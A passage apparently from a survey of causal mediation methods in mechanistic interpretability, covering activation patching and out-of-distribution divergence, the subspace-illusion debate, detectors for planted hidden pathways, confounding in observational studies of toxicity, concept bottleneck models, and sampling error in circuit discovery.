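In that patched run, the signal and the names each come from a real sentence, but no sentence produces the two together, because in an ordinary run the signal always matches the order of the names. The mismatch is useful because it shows how strongly the signal affects the output. Reordering the names in an ordinary run doesn't show this, since the right answer stays the same and the total effect is small.

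Later layers may respond to an unusual combination of activations in a way they never respond to text, so a patch could produce the expected answer through a computation that the model does not normally use.

### How an exchange leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with an activation of two numbers whose natural values fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One prompt gives the point c + (r, 0) and another gives c + (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first prompt and the second from the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

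√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural point. Most exchanges produce less extreme points. If the natural points are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random exchange in ten produces a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues prove that a convex region contains the results of all such exchanges between its points if and only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Activations whose coordinates vary together do not fill a box, so some exchanges take them outside the region they normally occupy.

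Exchanging a whole component raises the same problem at a larger scale. The component's output comes from a real run, but its sum with the bypass may not occur in any real run. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' parallelogram, only the two corners for the ordinary runs are guaranteed to be natural, not the two for the patched runs.

To find out how common this is in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods:

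- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts, at four token positions.
- With sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model with their reconstructions.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which direction or subspace to exchange so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They tested 1,000 activations in a 7-billion-parameter model.

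Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one set of vectors would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from natural activations than a second set of natural activations was. The altered activations are therefore unusual, but Grant and colleagues say that this doesn't make conclusions based on them wrong. Of the three methods, only DAS exchanges values between two prompts, so it is the closest to a natural effect.

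### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if the later computation gives the same output with or without it. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, an exchange that gives the number an unusual size but keeps its sign does not change the layer's output.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small circuit that reads four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has three units:

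unit 1 = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = x₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

Negative results become zero, and the circuit outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B activation should turn that activation into class A.

| Activation | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
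|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changes succeed, but the first works through unit 3, which no natural activation turns on. A researcher could not tell this from the score alone.

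Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero, and they take the loss of the effect as confirmation that divergence had caused the effect. However, the same step also cancels the second change, even though that change worked through unit 1, as a natural class A activation does. The step is flawed because the average of two natural activations may not be natural itself, and this one would not count as class A.

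A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the first altered activation produces class A when a separate context input is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the alteration, even a context input of 1 would not produce class C. Testing the patch only at low context values would miss the switch to class C.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Which units produce the effect may not matter to someone who wants to steer a model, but it matters a great deal to someone explaining how the model answers ordinary prompts.

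### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an exchange along a single direction can succeed through a hidden pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

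We now run the network on 1 and exchange the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from the run on 5. The activation along this direction is proportional to the sum of the first two units. The exchange changes the hidden activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the two runs along this direction comes from the disconnected unit, but the exchange adds part of this difference to the dormant unit, which passes it to the output.

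If 5 is the clean input and 1 is the reference, the total effect is 4. The direction's pure and total indirect effects are also 4, and its natural direct effect and the interaction are both zero. These values are correct, and they are the same for the third unit. The definition doesn't require the patched state to occur in an ordinary run. A correctly computed natural effect can therefore describe a route that the network never uses, and patching in both directions does not reveal this.

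The illusion disappears when we patch more of the layer. If we exchange the first two units completely, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The illusory direction lies in the plane of these two units, and the perpendicular direction in that plane, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has an effect of −4. Makelov and colleagues accept as an equivalent description that the layer contains two effects that normally cancel, and that patching the illusory direction alone separates them.

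They found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the name-order signal in the IOI task at the last token, first inside the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream after that layer. The two prompts differed only in the order of the names. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each exchange removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

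| What they exchanged | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, exchanging activations along one direction removed nearly half the logit difference, although exchanging the whole vector slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, all three main exchanges had large effects. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues treated the part that the name movers' queries do not read as disconnected. Other later components can still read that part, which may explain why it had some effect.

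They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the method can succeed where the model has learned nothing relevant.

The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit a fact at layers where tracing showed little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction of the MLP's hidden layer. Without the disconnected part of that direction, almost none of the edit's effect remained.

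### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a good explanation fail the test.

In the three-unit example network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect.

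This result depends on the length of the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, but the connected part has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it removes the loss, because the rescaled patch moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues note that the code for the original experiments does rescale it, but they say that rescaling would make the loss larger.

Their doubt about the test is still justified in this network, because the illusory direction also keeps 100% of its effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than the direction of the unit the network actually uses. The test fails because the output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and the connected part of every other direction points along that one. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test has far more directions to distinguish there.

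Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the signal, so one that removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. Directions trained within single heads of layer 8 changed 0% of answers, even in the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the signal. Counting changed answers would therefore dismiss real contributors as well as illusory ones.

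The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for other pairs. The IOI experiment does not have this problem, because they tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The two groups agree that the MLP carries little of the name-order signal and that the residual stream after layer 8 carries a lot. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The groups did not resolve how a researcher could recognise a hidden pathway in a network whose mechanism is unknown.

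### Scoring detectors against planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to language models so that they could test whether exchanged activations reflect normal computation. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she".

Each configuration contained 24 planted units. Each unit measured a later layer's input along some direction and activated only when that value exceeded a threshold set slightly above the largest value on any benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore stayed inactive in ordinary runs and left the model's answers unchanged. In three of the four designs, an active pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges or used new neurons that were normally inactive. In the fourth, it changed 128 existing neurons but kept each within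 its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-vector exchanges, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They then switched off the planted pathways. An intervention that had produced the intended answer only while those pathways were on had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

They compared tests that measure how far the patched vector is from natural ones with a test of their own that looks at later layers. Theirs forces every later neuron they analyse back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and calculates

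(score margin before − score margin after) / typical natural margin

A large value means the decision depends on unusual activity. A second version first moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, which can also correct unusual combinations.

The table gives each test's range of average results across models and tasks. Each result is the probability that a success produced by the wrong mechanism scores higher than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

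| Test | Pathways with neurons outside their ranges | Pathways with all neurons within range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusted for natural variation) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing neurons into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then forcing into range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

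Distance from nearby activations was often worse than chance at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. This partly reflects their design, which uses powerful pathways with thresholds just above the natural maximum. Real hidden pathways might need larger changes.

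The high scores for forcing neurons into range are also limited evidence for that test, because with the silent units it does almost the same thing as switching off the pathway, which is how Liu and Chen define the right answer. The fourth design is more demanding, and no test was reliable on it for every model. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware also changed some scores by up to 0.21.

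Even so, these results are evidence against methods that rely on distance alone. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score responses during language model training. The software uses Mahalanobis distance to flag unusual patched activations, then labels them harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. A genuine mediator can also have a large effect, so this rule could label as pernicious the components a researcher is looking for.

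*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Before patching, the activations at both positions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the clean ones, but patching recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one position and −1.4% at the other. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the recovery, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that responds only to the position with 24.3% recovery.

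Liu and Chen also applied the range test to unmodified models. No successful whole-vector exchange depended on activity that was out of range by more than a typical natural margin, and for ordinary DAS the highest rate was 0.8%. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway took neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when it did not. The low rates in unmodified models therefore suggest that successful exchanges there rarely rely on out-of-range pathways, but the test would miss nearly all wrong-mechanism successes that keep neurons within range.

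### Choosing the mediator

The choice of mediator affects how much of the patched state is new. Exchanging a whole head's output inserts an output the head really produced, so only its combination with the bypass may be unnatural. Exchanging one neuron also creates a new combination within the MLP layer, as in the disc example. Exchanging a direction changes many neurons at once and can give them values they don't take on any prompt, as happened to the dormant unit.

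Smaller units are still attractive because a head can carry several kinds of information, and the same information can be spread over several heads. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, intervening on a direction spanning the two most important heads of layer 8 changed fewer than 20% of answers, and the full result required the layer's other heads too. A researcher who tested only single heads would have missed a signal that could be found by using a direction across all of them.

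The method for finding the direction also matters, because DAS searches for whatever changes the output and will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the normal mechanism. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models with the more visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes got most of their margin from those pathways. For subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

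Penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. Nearly all the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

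Liu and Chen applied similar restrictions to unmodified Qwen, excluding the direction DAS had originally found and one or four of the main directions of variation. About 30% of the remaining successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these suspicious cases candidates, because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway. Pythia-6.9B showed no such cases in 2,232 successes under a similar restriction, perhaps because the genuine signal extended beyond the excluded directions.

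The researcher usually fixes a learned feature before measuring its effect, so the search cannot adapt the feature to a hidden pathway. But an autoencoder's reconstruction can be unnatural even before anyone changes a feature. Marks and colleagues kept the error term, which restores whatever the features leave out. Even then, changing one feature while the others stay the same can create a new combination of features.

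A researcher can compare the effect of any direction or feature with that of the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that exchanging the whole vector leaves a dormant part unchanged, so an effect that appears only for the direction is suspect. Wong and colleagues' multiple-choice result in Llama resembles this pattern, because one direction had a much larger effect than the whole vector. However, they found the direction with a probe rather than by maximising its effect, which makes an illusion less likely. The rest of the vector might also carry a real signal that opposes the direction's effect. Exchanging everything except the direction would measure that opposing signal's effect, and the range test could check whether the direction's effect depends on unusual activity in later layers.

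## Observational studies without matched prompts

A researcher studying how a model responds to hostile messages might have thousands of real ones but no polite versions to match them. The polite messages in the same collection are about other subjects and differ in length and style. Rewriting the hostile messages to be polite only partly solves this. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any edit also changes vocabulary, syntax and word statistics, so the treatment is never the intended concept alone. In other cases, the researcher has only records of activations and outputs from a model that nobody can run any more.

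Without patching, the researcher has to estimate effects from ordinary runs. This brings back confounding, even though the network is deterministic, because texts with the property of interest also differ from texts without it in other ways that affect the component and the output.

### A neuron that responds only to topic

Suppose a study has 800 messages, half about politics and half about cooking. The treatment is hostile wording, the mediator is a neuron that is either on or off, and the outcome is whether the model's reply is toxic. The neuron is on for 75% of political messages and 25% of cooking messages, whether or not the wording is hostile, and it has no effect on the reply.

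| Messages | Number | Neuron on | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, politics | 300 | 225 | 70% |
| Hostile, cooking | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Polite, politics | 100 | 75 | 60% |
| Polite, cooking | 300 | 75 | 10% |

Hostile wording raises the rate of toxic replies by 10 percentage points on either topic, and none of this passes through the neuron. But a researcher who ignores topic will find the neuron on for 62.5% of hostile messages and 37.5% of polite ones. Among hostile messages, 65% of replies are toxic when the neuron is on and 45% when it is off, because most of the messages that turn it on are political. The mediation formula then gives a total indirect effect of

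(0.625 − 0.375) × (0.65 − 0.45) = 0.05

which is half the true total effect, for a neuron that does nothing. Applying the formula within each topic corrects this. Hostile and polite political messages turn the neuron on equally often, and so do hostile and polite cooking messages, so the first factor is zero in both cases.

Balancing weights can also correct the estimate. Each message gets the weight

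P(wording) / P(wording given topic)

which is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for a hostile political message and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for a hostile cooking message. The 300 hostile political messages now count as 200, and so do the 100 hostile cooking messages. The polite messages balance in the same way, and the neuron is on for half of each group.

These weights correct only the link between wording and the neuron. Among hostile messages, toxic replies are still more common when the neuron is on (57.5%) than when it is off (32.5%), because topic still affects both the neuron and the reply. This does not bias the estimate here, because wording does not change the neuron, but it would for a neuron that responded to hostility. A mediation study therefore needs weights that also account for the mediator.

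### Toxicity and topic in two language models

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori, Heckerman and colleagues, 2024) used such weights to study which MLPs are responsible for toxic text. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2021) used a two-stage regression to remove confounding from concept-based explanations.

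In their causal graph, a question affects the reply both directly and through an internal unit. The topic of conversation affects both the question and the reply's toxicity. They argue that earlier mediation studies ignored topic, and so might have picked out units that respond to politics in general.

Bloomz, with 1.7 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. Another model, RoBERTa, turned each prompt into an embedding, a vector that summarises the text. The topics were three clusters of these embeddings. The mediator was the activation of one MLP at a time, out of 25 in Bloomz and 33 in Phi-3-mini.

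Let q be the question the model reads, q' a comparison question, n the MLP's activation and x the topic. Using Bayes' rule, we can write the weight for a run on q as

[P(q) / P(q given x)] × [P(n given q' and x) / P(n given q and x)]

The first factor balances topics, as in the example. The second gives more weight to runs whose activation would be typical of q'. The weighted average of the outcomes then estimates Y(q, M(q')) without patching.

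Estimating these probabilities directly led to extreme weights. Fotouhi and colleagues instead used entropy balancing, which keeps the weights as even as possible while removing linear correlations between the questions and the variables being balanced. They first reduced the embeddings and activations to 25 dimensions each, and later capped the highest and lowest 5% of the values they averaged.

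Adjusting for topic reduced the differences between MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it appears without the adjustment. They measured whole MLPs, so the result doesn't show which neurons gained or lost importance.

### What the toxicity study has to assume

A language model receives only the text, so topic can affect its reply only through the question. Topic can act as a confounder here only because 25 numbers do not capture the whole question. Anything else they leave out, such as style or the mention of a particular person, could also be a confounder, and three clusters are unlikely to account for all of it. The clusters' toxicity rates ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini, so the clusters explain little of the variation in toxicity.

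Adjusting for the whole text would remove the confounding but leave nothing to compare, because a given text always produces the same activation. Positivity, which requires different questions to be able to produce the same activation, would fail completely. Fotouhi and colleagues recognised this problem and reduced the number of dimensions to make such overlap more likely. But a summary with fewer dimensions leaves out more of the text, which allows more confounding. Their topics have a similar problem. They are clusters of the same embeddings that represent the questions, so no question could have had the same embedding and a different topic.

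In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) describe the same tension in studies of how wording affects readers. To compare positive and negative product reviews, a researcher might adjust for an embedding of the full review. But the embedding also encodes words such as "loved" and "hated", so it separates the two groups almost perfectly. Neubrander et al. prove that if a classifier can identify the treatment from the embedding with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of the texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of being treated, which leaves few texts for a fair comparison.

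Their remedy is to hide the words that define the treatment before learning the representation, which reduced bias in their simulations. Hiding these words would help a mediation study compare hostile messages with polite ones, but it wouldn't create overlap for the component, because the component's activation still depends on the complete text.

For each MLP, Fotouhi and colleagues average Y(q, M(q')) − Y(q) over all ordered pairs of questions, so every pair counts once in each direction. If the MLP's contribution simply adds to that of its bypass, the effects in the two directions cancel, and the MLP can score zero even if it transmits a lot of toxicity. Before extreme values are capped, the score equals minus half the average interaction. It therefore measures how much the output depends on the MLP's activation matching the rest of the question, as resample ablation does.

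A matched-prompt experiment needs no assumptions about topic clusters, overlap or weights. Fotouhi and colleagues compared their results only with their own unadjusted estimates. They did not test the effect of removing the units they identified, and left that to future work.

No replication appears to have been published. The closest later study is *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), which intervenes on activations and finds significant indirect effects for layers and components but not for individual neurons. It interprets this as evidence that a very sparse set of neurons mediates harmful behaviour. Many neurons with small individual effects would produce the same result, and that explanation would fit better with Fotouhi and colleagues' conclusion.

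### Adjusting where there is no confounding

Some researchers adjust for confounding even when they can intervene. In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove unimportant image tokens to make vision-language models faster. They estimate each token's effect from gradients, then subtract a correction for the token's association with the words in the question. They argue that misleading correlations in the training data, such as cars appearing on beaches, bias the gradients, and they assume that adjusting for the text removes this bias.

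In their own causal graph, however, the image influences all its tokens, and holding the text fixed does not block that path. The correction also seems unnecessary. For a given image and question, the researcher controls every token, so nothing confounds the effect of masking one. A misleading correlation may have shaped the model's weights, but any resulting reliance on the beach is a real effect that an accurate estimate should include.

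Zheng and colleagues also define the total effect as the natural direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. This sum leaves out the interaction. Their method preserves performance after removing up to 94.4% of image tokens, so its rankings are useful in practice. That result doesn't validate the correction or the decomposition, but they could test both by masking tokens one at a time on a sample of images.

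### A network with no bypass

In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the input only through a set of predicted concepts, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* builds a model of this kind, called CCW-Net, around an existing network. CCW-Net converts the network's last hidden layer into one vector, or slot, per concept, and a new output layer takes only the slots as input. In one task, the existing network flies one aircraft behind another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive.

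If we treat all the slots together as the mediator, setting them to their values from a' determines the output completely. Therefore Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a'), and

natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 0

Both indirect effects equal the total effect, and the interaction is zero. These results follow from the architecture, so they would hold even with random weights. They do not hold for a single slot, because the input can also affect the output through the other slots.

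A direct effect of zero also doesn't show that the slots contain only the concepts they are named after. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage of information about other concepts from leakage of extra information about the answer. CCW-Net allows both, because each slot in the aircraft task has 16 numbers and the concept labels train only the vector's length, leaving its direction free. Other models, described in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), add an explicit side channel because the concepts alone limit accuracy. The direct effect in those models can differ from zero, and measuring it would show how much the output depends on the side channel.

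To measure each slot's effect in CCW-Net, the study compares groups of inputs that differ in one concept, such as climbing and diving during lead pursuit. For each test input, it draws similar inputs from both groups and fills the slots with a mixture of their values. It then measures how the output changes when one slot switches from a climbing input's value to a diving input's value, and averages this change over the possible orders of switching the slots. These are interventional effects because the slot values come from random draws.

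This design is only partly observational, since the output layer runs on each mixture. The choice of slot values can introduce confounding. If the diving inputs also involve higher speeds than the climbing ones, some of the measured effect may come from speed.

The table gives the percentage of the slots' combined effect that came from concepts labelled as present. The causal training terms penalise, among other things, any effect from absent concepts. For birds, the study used a simpler measure, setting each concept to absent in turn.

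| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without causal training terms | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an empty slot adds nothing to the output. The causal training terms added only 2.3 points in driving, which is well within the uncertainty. CCW-Net imitated the driving less accurately than the earlier model, with a squared error of 0.0419 against 0.0015.

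In the aircraft percentages, the lead-pursuit slot's share comes from comparing climbing with diving while lead pursuit stays the same. A high percentage for present concepts shows that the slots for absent concepts have little effect, but the lead-pursuit slot could still carry information about other concepts. An effect in this comparison could even be a sign of leakage from the vertical manoeuvre.

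### Checking the estimates by experiment

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tested observational estimates of a concept's total effect against edited texts. They had people rewrite restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the noise, while keeping everything else the same. They then measured how much a classifier's output changed between the original and the rewritten review. Most of the explanation methods they tested predicted this change less accurately than a simple form of matching, which finds another review with the desired combination of opinions and compares the outputs.

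In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated longer texts, such as job applications, from causal graphs they had specified. The best matching method chose similar texts using a model trained on the same task. It ordered the effects of two concept changes correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for a method that asked a language model to edit the text. The matched texts came from the same generator as the correct answers, which probably favours matching. Real texts may also differ in ways that no causal graph includes.

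A researcher could apply the same kind of test to effects through a component by estimating them from natural texts, patching a sample of matched prompts, and checking whether the results agree. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) supports this use of experiments in the related problem of evaluating models from usage records when users' unrecorded needs affect both which model they choose and how satisfied they are. In that problem, experiments and simulated outputs are enough to identify the answer, and the records only make it more precise. If the same is true of activations, records from a model that no longer runs are useful mainly for suggesting components to test in a similar one that still runs.

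Both models in the toxicity study are still available, and together they have only 58 MLPs. Replacing each MLP's activation with one from a random prompt in the same topic cluster would test the reported rankings without any weights. To find out which MLPs transmit toxicity, researchers would need prompts that differ in hostility but not in topic, and they would need to record the direction of each patch. For CCW-Net, the aircraft simulator could produce two situations that differ only in whether the leading aircraft climbs or dives. Swapping one slot at a time between them would give each slot's natural indirect effect.

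## Sampling error, models with known mechanisms and an estimation procedure

Patching gives the exact natural effects for one pair of prompts. But most claims about a component cover far more prompts than anyone can run, so researchers patch a sample of pairs and use the sample average to estimate the average effect in the population, which introduces sampling error.

### The average and the spread

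Suppose a researcher draws n prompt pairs at random and calculates a head's pure indirect effect for each. If s is the standard deviation of these effects, the 95% confidence interval for the population average is approximately

average ± 1.96 × s / √n

With s = 1.5, the half-width is 0.09 for 1,000 pairs and 0.59 for 25. A researcher could therefore distinguish an average effect of 0.5 logits from zero with 1,000 pairs but not with 25.

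Adding pairs narrows the interval but leaves s roughly the same, because s measures how much the effect varies between prompts. Even with 1,000 pairs, s was larger than the mean pure effect for 22 of the 26 IOI heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. The four exceptions were two name movers and the two negative name movers. The third name mover, L10H0, had a mean pure effect of 0.82 with a half-width of 0.065, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. If its effects are normally distributed, restoring this head makes the model worse on about 22% of pairs.

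The interaction needs its own interval, so the researcher should calculate the interaction within each pair before averaging. For L11H10, a negative name mover, the pure effect was −0.849 ± 0.040 and the total indirect effect was −0.828 ± 0.039. Treating these estimates as independent would give an interaction of 0.021 ± 0.056, an interval that includes zero. But the two effects are positively correlated across prompts, so the interval from the individual pairs is only ± 0.006, and the interaction is clearly positive.

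The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the population, which is doubtful when many pairs share a sentence template. Vig and colleagues had 2,873 examples but only 17 templates. Suppose s is 1.5 and half of the variance comes from differences between templates. The simple formula gives a half-width of 0.05. If the researcher wants to generalise to new templates, the half-width is

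1.96 × √(1.125 / 17 + 1.125 / 2,873) ≈ 0.51

which is about nine times as large. More professions would barely reduce it, while more templates would.

Dividing each pair's effect by its total effect can also produce extreme values when the total effect is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a similar ratio, of a circuit's response to a change of prompt to the full model's response. For one sentence, the error in the ratio was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. The extreme values came mainly from sentences on which the full model's total effect was close to zero. If two pairs have total effects of 4 and 0.1 and indirect effects of 1 and 0.3, the average of the two ratios is 1.63, while the ratio of the averages is 0.32. It is safer to average the effects in logits first and divide afterwards,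 if at all.

### Why circuits change from sample to sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the search for a circuit depends on the prompts. They measured the noising effect of edges, the connections between components. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. For attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

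They then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the overlap exceeds 0.8.

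This instability comes from the cut-off. Many edges have similar small scores, so a slight change in the averages moves some of them into the circuit and others out. The variation in exact effects does not explain the instability by itself, because with 1,000 prompts, even an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has an average known to within about 6%. The measure used by Méloux and colleagues counts every edge equally, and they acknowledge that a stable core might survive while the edges around it change.

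Some of the least stable circuits also matched the full model poorly. For the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing the search settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, one of which had an overlap of 0.071 with the typical circuit. These circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so a researcher would have had reason to reject them anyway.

The effect of prompt wording is less clear. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, higher than for bootstrap samples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each sentence separately, and in GPT-2 small the subject-verb agreement templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, and averaging scores over many prompts can hide differences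 between sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every template. Limiting a claim to stated templates avoids this problem.

### Stopping early and choosing the largest effect

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true average if the researcher fixes the number of pairs in advance. Many researchers instead look at the results as they arrive and stop when the effect seems clear. If the true effect is zero and they check ten times, evenly spaced, the chance that at least one of the ten confidence intervals excludes zero is about 19%.

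Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version is for scores between 0 and 1. It divides the allowed error, δ, among all possible sample sizes, giving the nth one

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, so the chance that any interval in the whole sequence misses the true average is at most δ. The half-width after n pairs is

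√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 pairs this is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the corresponding interval with n fixed in advance.

A second version is usually much narrower. For each possible value of the average, it simulates a gambler who bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The method therefore rules out every value for which the gambler reaches that amount. Asiaee tested both versions on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, which recovered 96% to 97% of the total effect when patched into the reference run. After 2,000 pairs, the half-width was 0.070 for the first version and 0.005 for the second. The second needed 102 to 118 pairs to confirm that recovery was at least 90%.

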